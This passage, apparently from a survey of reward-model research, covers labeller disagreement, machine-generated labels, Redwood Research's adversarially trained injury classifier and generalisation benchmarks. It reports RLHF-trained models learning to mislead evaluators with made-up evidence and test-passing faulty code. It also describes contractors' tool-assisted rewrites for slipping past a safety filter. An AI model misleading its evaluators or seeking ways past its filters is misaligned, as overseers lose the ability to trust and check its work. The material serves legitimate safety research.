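Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that asking many people about each close pair of answers would be far too expensive. If between 30% and 70% of people prefer the first answer, estimating that share to within 10 percentage points takes 28 to 97 labels, depending on the confidence required.

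One proposed method is to train a first reward model on all the data, remove the pairs to which it gives similar scores, and train again on the rest. Reward models trained this way improved despite having less data. But the filter relies on a model trained on the same labels, so it will tend to keep pairs that the first model confidently ranks in the wrong order. It may also remove the pairs that matter most for alignment, such as an honest answer paired with one that misleads only in a detail.

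### Why labellers disagree

Some disagreement comes from carelessness, as with the crowdworkers in the pronoun study. Screening and repeated labels work well against it because careless mistakes are fairly random.

Clearer questions can raise agreement between workers. *Safe RLHF* (2023) compared two ways of asking crowdworkers about the same kind of answers. Workers agreed 61.65% of the time when asked for one overall preference. When asked about helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. A single question leaves each worker to decide how to weigh helpfulness against safety. Meta also collected the two judgements separately.

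How a company trains its labellers can affect the labels. In NVIDIA's data, labellers from Scale AI often gave strong preferences, while those from another company, Translated, more often called one answer only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have taught its labellers to be decisive, though Translated's labellers also had different and perhaps easier prompts. A reward model that learns from the strength of preferences could learn these labelling habits as well as the labellers' judgements.

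People may also understand the question but disagree because they want different things. *Diverging Preferences* found a weighted kappa of only 0.268 in MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair. Bai and colleagues noticed that people who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores when others reviewed their choices, so dismissing labellers for low agreement would have penalised those who chose hard subjects.

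Majority voting hides this kind of disagreement. If 60% of people find a joke acceptable and 40% find it insulting, the label is "acceptable", and the reward model's training data may contain no record of the objections. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that a minority group's views should perhaps count for more when an answer mainly affects that group. They also acknowledge that their contractors, mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia, did not represent everyone who would use the model.

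### Answers that labellers cannot judge

Errors are hardest to notice when all the labellers make them because the work is too difficult to check. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that did not work, although their instructions warned them about invented links. The reward model had a similar weakness. In one test question about how American presidential elections work, it strongly favoured a fluent explanation with subtle mistakes over an answer that admitted to not knowing.

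*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes this problem worse. It used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, the model wrote a program.

For the reading task, the researchers trained one reward model on people's judgements of such arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers. By January 2024 the site had collected around 240,000 votes from over 90,000 users, according to *Chatbot Arena* (2024). For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they imitated people's habits by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests.

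The researchers hired 35 people for the reading task and 10 students for the programming task to judge the model's answers from before and after reinforcement learning. The evaluators had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and they did not know which version of the model had produced an answer.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
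|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

People approved of the models' answers more than before, but the answers were barely more often correct. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions and spent slightly longer on programs than before, so they had not started putting in less effort.

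The trained models had become better at producing answers that looked right. On the reading task, their wrong answers contained more convincing made-up evidence and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the tests that evaluators wrote, so people who relied on those tests accepted them. The researchers had not trained the models to deceive. They also trained models using the correct answers as the reward. Those models gave more correct answers and misled people far less, so the original rewards caused the problem.

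The time limits probably made the effect larger. A passage averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people could not read in three minutes, so evaluators had to rely on the model's argument. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters. Still, these conditions resemble ordinary labelling, where a comparison takes seconds or a few minutes. Low pay was not the main problem, since Wen and colleagues paid $3 for each correct judgement about a passage and $1.50 for each wrong one, both more than the $1.30 estimated for an ordinary comparison.

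A classifier trained on such labels would learn what persuades people within three minutes. Adding a second and third labeller would help little, because they would be misled by many of the same arguments.

### Labels written by machines

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic replaced human labels about harm with labels from a language model. The model compared pairs of answers using a list of written principles that people had chosen.

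Labels from a model can cost far less than human labels. Banerjee and colleagues produced comparisons of helpfulness for $0.0102 each, or about $102 for 10,000, against $13,000 at their estimated human price. The model price includes writing the conversations and asking a judge model 32 times which answer was better. The strongest models cost much more. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a study of opinions in text, estimates about $0.36 per example for GPT-5.2 Pro, close to the £0.41 paid for labels from three crowdworkers. A model running on the researchers' own hardware would cost at most about $0.0025 per example.

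Banerjee and colleagues then spent equal amounts on human and machine comparisons and trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. An AI judge measured how often each model's answers beat reference answers.

Human data never outperformed machine data at budgets up to $1,000. That amount bought only 769 human comparisons, while most of the improvement from machine data came within the first few hundred dollars. Human data matched machine data on helpfulness only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models. It never did so on summarisation. Qwen-2.5-7B's summaries beat the reference summary 41% of the time before training, but only 20% of the time after training on 230 human comparisons. The model needed about 6,000 comparisons to recover.

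These results make a good case for starting with machine labels when money is short, but the human and machine datasets also contained different prompts and answers, so better text may explain part of the difference. Another AI model judged the comparisons, and it may have shared some of the labelling model's preferences. In a check of 50 comparisons per task, this judge agreed with two members of the research team about as often as they agreed with each other.

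Human data was not always good either. One of the human datasets inferred preferences from Reddit votes, and training on it made all three models less helpful. Answers on Reddit can get votes for being funny or for being seen early, as well as for being useful.

The main objection to machine labels is that the new classifier inherits the labelling model's mistakes. Wang and colleagues point out that data labelled by GPT-4 can be no better than GPT-4's judgement, which was right 86.0% of the time on a standard test for reward models. GPT-4 also tends to rate its own answers, and those of models trained to imitate it, above others. *MM-RLHF* (2025), a dataset for models that handle images as well as text, used more than 50 human annotators because GPT-4o was significantly worse than experts at comparing answers. Newer models do better, but a mistake is hard to find if the same model, or a closely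 related one, makes it in both the answers and the labels.

Asking the judge many times does not remove such a blind spot, because repeated votes from one model can cancel out its random errors but not its consistent biases. In Banerjee and colleagues' data, an average of 91.9% of the 32 votes on each helpfulness pair went the same way.

### Written rules and selected examples

Developers can break the standard into small questions for a model, instead of asking it which response is better overall. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) does this for refusals. A simplified rule gives 7 points to a response that briefly apologises and says the model can't help, takes off a point for each fault, such as a judgemental tone, and gives 1 point to any response with forbidden content. A fitted formula turns the answers to these questions into a safety reward, which developers add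 to the score from a reward model trained only for helpfulness.

Researchers already have to write detailed rules for human labellers, and this method reuses them. If the policy on refusals changes, they can edit a rule and fit the formula again without paying for a new round of comparisons. It's also easier to check whether a machine can recognise an apology than whether it can recognise a good answer. But the method covers only faults that somebody has thought to write down. It suits the style of a refusal much better than the misleading arguments in Wen and colleagues' experiment, which evaluators failed to notice.

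Another way to save money is to let machines label most examples and send people only the difficult ones. *CrowdAgent* (2025), a system for managing several kinds of labeller, does this for a task involving pictures and sentences. The Skywork team used a similar approach on a much larger scale, with people fully verifying fewer than 500,000 pairs and automatic methods selecting and correcting tens of millions more. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs brought almost no improvement.

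The Skywork team credits the small share of human labels with most of the gains. That is plausible, because the automatic stage built on the human one. But the largest improvement came during the automatic stage, so the two contributions are hard to separate.

Selection also depends on knowing which examples are difficult. A model's uncertainty is a natural guide, and Hollinsworth and colleagues use a lie detector for a related purpose, sending suspicious answers to a more reliable labeller. But uncertainty doesn't identify the examples that a model gets wrong with confidence. Anthropic's reward model scored the fluent, mistaken explanation of American elections much higher than the honest answer, so a system that sent only close calls to experts would have kept the wrong label. Experts can find such errors only if they also check a random sample of the examples on which the model is confident.

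## Redwood Research's injury classifier

In August 2021, Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety lab, began a project that mainly involved finding examples that a classifier confidently got wrong. The lab was interested in situations where a single failure could be catastrophic, so good average performance would not be enough. It assumed that people could judge any one output correctly but were too slow and expensive to check them all. A classifier trained on their judgements would have to do the checking, and it would have to catch almost every failure.

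In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used physical injury in fiction as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. They call the choice arbitrary, but they wanted a task simple enough for non-experts to label and for small models to do tolerably well.

The system read three sentences of a story and had to add a fourth that did not introduce an injury. The generator, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model trained on fan fiction, proposed a sentence. The classifier, with 304 million parameters, estimated the probability that the sentence introduced an injury. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and drew another, up to 100 times. Like best-of-n sampling, this method left the generator's weights unchanged, but it returned the first acceptable sentence rather than the best one.

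In the second stage of the 2021 plan, the classifier would provide the reward for training the generator, so that the generator no longer needed a filter. Redwood Research dropped this stage, arguing in its May 2022 report that ordinary reinforcement learning could make a generator 99.9% reliable, after which the filter would rarely need a second draw and would require almost no extra computation. According to a later note on the report, the team no longer completely stood by this reasoning. The team never trained the story generator against the classifier, so the results on ordinary stories come from a generator that had not been optimised to get past it.

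### What the labels recorded

A sentence counted as injurious if, on its most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an existing injury was worse than the story had suggested. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death also counted. Damage to robots and skeletons did not count, but the definition left some cases in fan fiction unclear, such as injuries to vampires, which labellers had to ask about.

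More than 100 people labelled examples, although 25 of them produced over 95% of the labels. New labellers first had to match the staff's answers on ten examples. Labellers could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". During training, the researchers counted "unsure" as an injury to make the classifier cautious. Most of the training examples (89%) received only one label.

Redwood took more care with the test set of 100,033 examples. Two people labelled each example, and a more trusted auditor settled disagreements. Labellers disagreed on only 391 examples (0.39%), which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.92, roughly twice the figure for OpenAI's contractors. On examples that contractors had written to fool the classifier, labellers disagreed 10.2% of the time.

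Ziegler and colleagues do not report an error rate for individual labellers or how long each label took. Redwood's report gives a price of about $10,000 for 30,000 labels, or 33 cents each. At that rate, labelling the test set twice would cost about $67,000.

| Examples | Number | Labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Training: stories selected for likely injuries | 166,210 | 10% |
| Training: written by contractors | 1,492 | 46% |
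| Training: paraphrased by GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% |
| Training: rewritten with a special tool | 4,904 | 62% |
| Test: stories chosen at random | 100,033 | 2.4% |

The team also labelled about 106,000 examples to choose between versions of the classifier. It therefore used more than half of the examples it paid to label for checking classifiers rather than training them.

### Training on deliberately hard examples

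People could easily fool the first classifier, which had learned only from the ordinary stories. The researchers had people look for its mistakes, added those mistakes to the training data, and trained it again, a method called *adversarial training*.

At first, contractors wrote examples on a web page that displayed the classifier's score. They could submit an example if they believed it contained an injury and its score was below 5%. Other people then labelled the submitted examples. They found an injury in fewer than half of those used for training, and the rest stayed in the data with their new labels.

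Writing such examples was slow, so the team had GPT-3, a much larger language model, paraphrase them. The team then sent human labellers the paraphrases that the classifier accepted as safe. Only about a fifth were injurious, but people can check a paragraph much faster than they can write one.

In the last and strongest attack, contractors edited an injurious example until the classifier accepted it. A tool highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. Partway through, the researchers retrained the classifier on the examples they had collected, and the time needed for each successful example rose from 13 minutes to 22.

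Many of the results were borderline, and readers had to infer the injury from a remark or a figure of speech. The task encouraged this because contractors had to lower the classifier's score while keeping some injury in the text. Ziegler said in an interview (Filan, 2022, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*) that the contractors relied on a handful of strategies and had probably left much of the space of possible examples unexplored.

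The team also tried training language models to write hard examples, rewarding them for text on which two injury classifiers strongly disagreed. The classifiers often disagreed because one had flagged text that contained no injury, rather than because the other had missed an injury. The language models' examples were also too similar to each other.

The team trained four classifiers to measure the effect of the hard examples. The baseline learned from ordinary stories alone, and each of the others added one more kind of hard example. The team removed an ordinary example for every hard one it added, so all four classifiers had 166,210 training examples. Any improvement would come from the kind of data, not the amount.

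### A very strict threshold

The researchers set the thresholds as low as they could without making the stories noticeably worse. They asked people to compare filtered sentences with unfiltered ones. A 50% preference for the filtered sentences would mean no difference in quality. They chose thresholds that rejected any sentence the classifier rated as more than about 0.2% likely to involve injury.

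| Classifier | Injuries missed, of 2,447 | False positive rate | Injuries per 100,000 filtered outputs (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 25.5% | 3.0 (0 to 7.0) |
| With hand-written examples | 3 | 27.0% | 4.9 (0 to 10.0) |
| With paraphrases as well | 2 | 27.8% | 3.4 (0 to 8.0) |
| With tool-assisted rewrites as well | 2 | 24.5% | 2.2 (0 to 5.6) |

Without a filter, about 2,400 outputs in 100,000 contained an injury. The baseline classifier, trained without hard examples, cut that to about three, so the strict threshold and the ordinary labels account for nearly all of the improvement on familiar stories.

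The resulting false positive rate was about 25%. The baseline flagged roughly ten harmless sentences for every injurious one, but when a classifier is used as a filter, a false positive only means generating another sentence. People preferred the filtered sentences over unfiltered ones between 49.2% and 49.6% of the time. In a test of 5,000 prompts per classifier, at most 13 prompts produced no acceptable sentence in 100 attempts.

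Strict filtering without much loss of quality is unusually easy in storytelling, because a story can continue in many equally good ways. Filan contrasted this with the board game Go, where a player has to find one of a few strong moves, and Ziegler agreed that such a strict filter would probably do more damage in a task like that. The team also tested only one added sentence at a time, and small losses of quality might add up over a whole story.

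### Familiar stories and new attacks

On familiar stories, the hard examples made no measurable difference. The classifiers' errors also looked similar at more lenient thresholds, where there were many more misses to compare. This is mildly encouraging, because the team had replaced about a tenth of the ordinary training data with very different text without a measurable loss in performance on these stories.

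The "familiar" inputs were narrow because the researchers had trained the generator on the first part of an archive sorted by file name, and by accident much of that part was fan fiction about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. Ziegler agreed with Filan that the test might therefore cover only particular kinds of injury.

To test the classifiers on unfamiliar inputs, contractors attacked all four at the strict thresholds. Each day, the researchers assigned each contractor a classifier at random without revealing which. Ziegler and colleagues report that contractors using the tool took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the baseline classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the tool, they averaged 20 minutes for the baseline and 44 for the final classifier.

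The final classifier also caught most of the examples that contractors had written to fool earlier versions. The earlier versions missed most of the examples written to fool the final one, so most of the final classifier's remaining weaknesses were ones that training had not fixed, rather than introduced.

Those results show better resistance to the kinds of attack used in training. They are much weaker evidence about other attacks, because similar contractors using the same tool produced both the training examples and the test. The team later suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of the contractors' rewriting, which it could do without getting any better at recognising injuries.

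There is weak evidence of a broader benefit. A researcher rated how blatant the injury was in ten examples per classifier, without knowing which classifier each example had fooled. The injuries seemed somewhat less blatant in the examples that fooled the later classifiers, but this is one person's judgement of 40 examples.

Anyone who looked for a failure could still find one in less than an hour. Redwood reported that finding one of the baseline's failures cost $8 with the tool, whereas finding one by labelling random outputs would cost $10,000. As a reader objected under the report, the fairer comparison is with people searching without the tool. Their searches took 20 minutes, which would cost about $12 at the same hourly rate, so nearly all of the saving came from searching deliberately instead of labelling random outputs. In an earlier informal trial with a single contractor, the tool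 had seemed to make the search ten times faster, but in the fuller comparison it was only 1.5 to 1.7 times faster.

A failure rate of three in 100,000 therefore holds only for a generator that doesn't search for the classifier's mistakes. The researchers expected that a future misaligned system might search for ways past its filter, so they let contractors write sentences that the generator would almost never produce.

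### Why 100,000 labels were too few

The best classifier missed two examples and the worst missed three. Suppose one classifier lets through an average of two injuries per 100,000 stories, another lets through one, and their mistakes are independent. In a test of this size, the better classifier would tie with or lose to the other about 39% of the time by chance.

Proving a very low failure rate is expensive even for a single classifier. To be 95% sure that a system fails less than once in a million outputs, developers need about three million outputs in a row without a failure. At 33 cents each, the labels would cost about $1 million, even though an ordinary reader can understand the task in a few seconds.

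Estimating the rate for the whole system is harder than counting misses. After some prompts, nearly everything the generator writes is violent, so the system draws again and again and the classifier gets many chances to make a mistake. A random sample of single sentences contains few accepted ones from such prompts, although the finished system would have to return a sentence for them too. The researchers corrected for this by giving each accepted sentence a weight:

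w(x) = 1 / (share of sentences accepted after prompt x)

Redwood Research estimated the share of sentences the classifier accepts for each prompt by running it on 100 of them. If it accepts 5%, each accepted sentence for that prompt, including any miss, gets a weight of 20. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the misses divided by the total weight of all accepted sentences.

Ziegler and colleagues warn that the uncertainty is probably larger than their intervals, because weights were as high as 100 and the sample may have contained no misses from the riskiest prompts. One more miss with a weight of 100 would have raised the baseline's estimated failure rate from 0.003% to about 0.1%.

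Labelling mistakes also matter at this scale. The labellers disagreed about 391 test examples, nearly 200 times as many as the baseline missed. If the auditor settled 1% of those disagreements wrongly, about four labels would be wrong, enough to change the ranking of the classifiers. Because of a misunderstanding with the labelling company, the test set also lacked an "unsure" option, so labellers had to give a definite answer even for unclear sentences.

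The four classifiers missed only four different sentences between them, and the researchers considered just one of those clearly injurious. The baseline missed that sentence and the final classifier caught it, but the final classifier missed a more ambiguous one that the baseline caught. Both missed the same number of sentences, although the final classifier's errors were arguably less serious.

Labelling only the examples that the classifier has most likely got wrong would cost less, but Redwood Research noticed a problem with this in 2021. Any method that can find likely mistakes can also become part of the classifier. If a second model often spots injuries that the first one misses, developers can run both and reject whatever either of them flags. This improves the classifier, but the remaining mistakes are ones that neither model can find.

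Labelling examples just on the safe side of the threshold is a more efficient way to find mistakes. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, a sentence scored 99.1% safe is nine times as likely to be unsafe as one scored 99.9% safe. This is a good way to collect training data, but measuring reliability still requires random sampling, because labelling only near the threshold misses the unsafe sentences with the highest safety scores.

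### Redwood's later assessment

Redwood originally hoped to build a filter that anyone would have almost no chance of getting past, and planned to offer a bounty to anyone who did. After the paper came out, a team member used the tool for about 40 minutes to produce a sentence in which a character clearly dies. The classifier gave the sentence a 0.10% chance of being injurious, low enough to pass the filter.

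Redwood Research then added a note to its report calling the tone "overly positive considering our somewhat weak results". Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing" because the hard examples had not improved reliability on ordinary stories and the gains against attacks were modest.

Ziegler partly blamed the definition of injury, which was so broad that reasonable readers could disagree about many of the test sentences. He would have preferred a narrow definition for the test, limited to clear failures, and a wider one for the training labels, to give the classifier a margin of safety around those failures.

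The model's size was another limitation. Ziegler wrote in a comment under the report that 4,900 tool-assisted examples were not many for a classifier with 304 million parameters that had to recognise thousands of ways someone could get hurt. He expected larger models to learn more from each example.

The small size of the models also makes the experiment harder to apply to misaligned AI. A classifier that can't infer a death from a remark has failed through lack of capability, and a more capable model might avoid the mistake without any adversarial training. Redwood anticipated this in 2021 and proposed to excuse the classifier for missing any injury that the generator couldn't recognise either. The researchers would check this by having the generator continue the story and seeing whether the continuation treated the character as hurt. They never settled on a precise rule, and the final test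 counted every injury.

Ziegler concluded that future experiments should use failures that a system can't produce by accident, such as a series of actions intended to deceive the people monitoring it. For its next experiments, however, the team chose much simpler tasks in which a short program could recognise every failure. That removed the cost of human labels and let the researchers try new attacks and training methods much faster.

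## Reward models tested on inputs unlike their training data

Redwood's classifier had to recognise one kind of event in one kind of story. A chat assistant's reward model has to score answers to whatever users ask, and developers can label only a small share of those answers. People can't reliably check some of them, so developers have to trust the reward model to apply what it learned from easy cases to cases that nobody labelled.

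It is hard to test a reward model directly on questions that experts can't answer, because any test needs correct labels. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, instead trained a reward model on one task that people can check and tested it on another. If a reward model can't apply the same standard to both tasks, developers have little reason to trust it on those questions.

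### Sixty-nine changes of task

GENIES has 69 pairs of training and test tasks in eight categories. In six categories, the test task differs greatly from the training task. It has a new subject, harder questions, better answers, another language or format, a different setting such as a textbook or a story, or puzzles unlike most text on the web. The other two categories test whether the model copies human failings or relies on a feature, such as length, that went with good answers in training but doesn't in the test.

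Every example has an instruction and two answers, one of which follows the instruction better. To keep labelling cheap, the researchers had ChatGPT write all or part of most datasets. A student who checked samples from seven datasets agreed with 93.8% of the labels on average. The main reward model was LLaMA-30B, a 30-billion-parameter language model, which the researchers fine-tuned on about 650 examples at a time.

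In one of the larger changes of subject, a reward model trained only on Python programming picked the better answer about American history 84% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. After training on easy pattern puzzles, it scored 75% on much harder ones. These results suggest that it had learned something as general as "follow the instruction".

The traps support a different conclusion. In one of them, the better answer is always the shorter one in the training set and always the longer one in the test set. "Follows the instruction" and "is shorter" therefore fit the training labels equally well, a small example of Yudkowsky's point about labels and concepts. Judging by the published scores, the fine-tuned reward model chose the wrong answer almost every time on the test set.

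In another test, the researchers trained the reward model on ordinary requests and exam questions, then tested it on instructions that included a bribe to disobey. A simplified example is to name an animal that barks and not to answer in capitals, even though doing so would earn you $100. The reward model was no better than guessing at telling obedient answers from disobedient ones, although nothing in its training labels had favoured taking bribes.

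### A preference for likely text

Clymer and colleagues found that the reward models' successes and failures were both linked to *perplexity*, which is low when a language model assigns high probability to a text's words on average. The reward models chose the answer with the lower perplexity, according to the original language model, on 70% of the test examples, but chose the correct answer on only 66%.

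The rule works well on many ordinary questions because there are more ways to be wrong than right, and wrong answers are often less predictable. It fails when the correct answer is unusual. For instance, people rarely ask for a wrong answer to a science question, so a wrong answer looks unlikely even when the instruction is to give one. The last column of the table gives the accuracy a model reached after training on the test task or a cleaned version of it.

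| Trained on | Tested on | Likely-text rule | Reward model | Trained on the test task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Bribes to disobey | 48% | 46% | 92% |
| Code | Requests for wrong answers | 18% | 42% | 95% |
| Code | Common misconceptions | 41% | 59% | 94% |
| Pattern puzzles | Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | 37% | 13% | 100% |
| Pattern puzzles | Answers that repeat a user's mistake | 52% | 94% | 97% |

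The language model could learn all five test tasks, so the low scores came from what it learned in training rather than from lack of ability. The last row shows that the outcome can also be much better than the rule predicts.

It isn't clear why reward models follow the rule so often. They may have learned it from the training data, where it picked the right answer 78% of the time in the six categories of large changes. If so, they should have followed it more closely when it worked better in training, but this relationship was weak. The researchers suggest instead that models most readily pick up features common in their pretraining text, though the evidence for this is also weak.

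Larger models did better on the large changes but no better on the traps, and they more often made the same mistakes as the rule. The models had only 3 to 30 billion parameters and all date from 2023, so the trend may not hold for current ones. However, *RM-Distiller* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a standard reward model, which failed a test of known biases because it relied on superficial patterns.

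For most of the shifts tested, replacing about six of the 650 training examples with examples from the test task completely changed the result. The length trap was an exception, as the model still preferred short answers even when one in ten training examples showed that a longer answer could be better.

### Reading the answer from the model's activations

Clymer and colleagues then collected 15 of the hardest shifts into a benchmark and compared ordinary fine-tuning with several alternatives. The best was *mass mean shift*, which is a kind of probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its text. It leaves the language model's weights unchanged and works in four steps:

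1. Run the model on each training instruction with the good answer and then with the bad one. Record the output of every attention head (a component that passes information between words) at the last token.
2. For each head, train a simple classifier to tell good answers from bad ones by that head's output alone. Keep the 48 heads whose classifiers are most accurate.
3. In each of these heads, average the outputs for good answers and subtract the average for bad answers. The result is a direction that should point from "doesn't follow the instruction" to "follows it".
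4. For a new pair of answers, A and B, subtract B's outputs from A's and measure how well the difference lines up with the direction in each head. If the average over the 48 heads is positive, choose A.

In symbols, the direction for head h is d_h = mean(good) − mean(bad), and the score is

score(A, B) = average over h of cos(a_h(A) − a_h(B), d_h)

where a_h is the head's output and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones.

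Suppose a head outputs only two numbers, one for obedience and one for length. If good answers average (3, 2) and bad ones (1, 2), the direction is the difference, (2, 0), so length has no effect. If the good answers in training are always short, the averages might be (3, 1) and (1, 5), which gives the direction (2, −4). If a long, obedient answer at (3, 5) is then compared with a short, disobedient one at (1, 1), the difference is (2, 4). Its cosine with the direction is −0.6, so the method scores the disobedient answer higher. Averaging therefore removes features that vary at random but keeps those that always accompany good answers.

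The benchmark score is the gain in accuracy over the likely-text rule, divided by the accuracy the model can reach when trained on the test task. The highest possible score was about 48%. Mass mean shift scored 12% and ordinary fine-tuning scored 4%. Fine-tuning was more accurate on examples like those in training (94% against 86%), so a developer who tested only on such examples would have chosen the method that did worse on new ones.

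Even mass mean shift was close to or below chance on 6 of the 15 shifts. Almost all of its lead over fine-tuning comes from two shifts, the length trap and the test with answers that repeat a user's mistake. On the length trap, it was right about 60% of the time, only slightly better than chance, while the fine-tuned model was nearly always wrong.

### New prompts and new answers

GENIES usually changes the instructions and the answers together. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) changed them separately. They tested a reward model that compares English summaries by machine-translating the original texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish or German.

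| Original text | Summaries | Accuracy | Average gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5 points |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8 points |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0 points |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8 points |

New answers lowered accuracy by about 6.6 points and new prompts by only 2. Accuracy was lowest when the text and its summary were in the same foreign language, so a mismatch between their languages, such as a French summary of an English text, can't be the main reason for the drop. Translation may have made the differences between good and bad summaries less clear, so part of the drop could come from harder comparisons.

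This result is a problem for training, where developers can keep the prompts the same but the policy's answers keep changing. The reward model's confidence is also an unreliable sign of when its accuracy has dropped. When LeVine and colleagues replaced, added or deleted random words in the answers, heavy changes made the reward model appropriately unsure, but with light changes its accuracy fell faster than its confidence. They also tried to detect unfamiliar inputs from the reward scores. For translated summaries, the detector had an AUC of 0.73, and at the threshold that caught 95% of them, it also flagged 71% of the familiar summaries.

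Sensitivity to new answers also depends on how a reward model computes its score. The usual kind, with its extra output layer, is called *explicit*. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without that layer and trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs. Researchers can still calculate an *implicit* reward from the resulting policy:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

This comes from solving the earlier optimal-policy formula for the reward and dropping a constant that is the same for every answer to a prompt. The reward is positive for answers that training made more likely and negative for those it made less likely.

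Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit reward models on the same preference data, using three language models with 2 or 7 billion parameters. The two kinds were about equally accurate on data like the training data, where the explicit model did better in 52% of comparisons. On other datasets, the explicit model did better in over 90% of comparisons, and the implicit model was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at worst.

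That difference also affected the policies. The researchers had each kind of reward model choose between a policy's new answers, trained the policy on those choices, and repeated the process. Both policies started out beating GPT-4's answers 10.1% of the time. After two rounds, the rate was 13.9% for the policy trained with the explicit reward model and 11.1% for the other.

One proposed explanation was that an implicit reward model must be able to write a good answer as well as recognise one. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested this with the puzzle of finding a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. Their implicit reward model distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit one, but it never produced a valid route.

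The difference between implicit and explicit reward models has been traced to wording. Raising an implicit reward for an answer makes its particular words more likely. This may not raise the reward for a paraphrase that uses different words, and can even lower it. An explicit reward model scores an internal representation of the whole answer, which can be similar for two sentences with the same meaning. In experiments with six language models, explicit reward models did better on paraphrased and translated answers, while implicit ones did as well or better when the subject changed to maths or code.

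### What the benchmarks measure

Developers usually compare reward models on public benchmarks. RewardBench, an early one, has about 3,000 comparisons covering chat, reasoning and safety, according to *Reason Only When Needed* (2026). *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) notes that later research has questioned whether accuracy on such narrow, fixed datasets predicts how well a reward model will generalise or train a policy.

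*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) was designed to be a broader test and closer to actual use. The researchers collected requests from real users in 49 kinds of situation, such as translation, emotional support and questions about crime, and built more than 18,000 pairs of answers. They also tested whether a reward model could rank the best answer in a list above every weaker one, as best-of-n sampling requires. Results on this harder test more accurately predicted how well a reward model would choose answers on other benchmarks.

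The reward models performed unevenly across tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as a judge, ranked first of 19 on helpfulness but only twelfth at picking the most harmless answer from a list. GPT-4o ranked first overall, but this is weaker evidence of its ability because another version of GPT-4 had written the labels. In a sample of 200 pairs, those labels matched people's choices 75.4% of the time for helpfulness and 78.0% for harmlessness.

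*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a more direct successor to GENIES, tests whether reward models adjust to what a user has asked for. Each of its 1,097 cases has four answers in different styles and four requests, each suited to one of the answers. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery calls for a short, formal answer, while a request for a talk to teenagers about community safety calls for a longer, casual one. A reward model that ranked the four answers the same way for every request would pick the right one exactly 25% of the time.

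The best of 24 reward models scored 49.27%. On pairs, where guessing gives 50%, the best score was 69.97%, from one of the Skywork-Reward-V2 models. The request therefore affects current reward models' scores, but often not enough to outweigh a preference for another answer. The benchmark mostly measures style, so a reward model could do badly on it and still recognise dangerous behaviour. The results also confirm the earlier finding about implicit rewards. Of two reward models from the Tulu 3 family, the explicit one was right on 62.7% of pairs and the DPO-trained one on 55.4%.

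### Weak-to-strong generalisation

All these experiments test whether a reward model trained on good labels can judge new cases. Developers of very capable AI may have a harder problem, because the labels will be flawed when people can't fully understand the behaviour they are judging. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a large pretrained model may already be able to tell, for example, whether code does what the user wanted. Imperfect labels might then be enough to show it which concept to use, without teaching it the labellers' mistakes.

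The team, at OpenAI, tested this by using a small model in place of the human labeller. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on the results. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct labels, to show what it could do at best. Their main measure was the share of the gap between the small model and this best case that the large model closed:

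performance gap recovered = (large model with weak labels − small model) / (large model with correct labels − small model)

Suppose the small model is 60% accurate, and the large model is 70% accurate when trained on the small model's labels and 80% accurate when trained on correct ones. The large model trained on the small model's labels has then recovered half of the gap between 60% and 80%.

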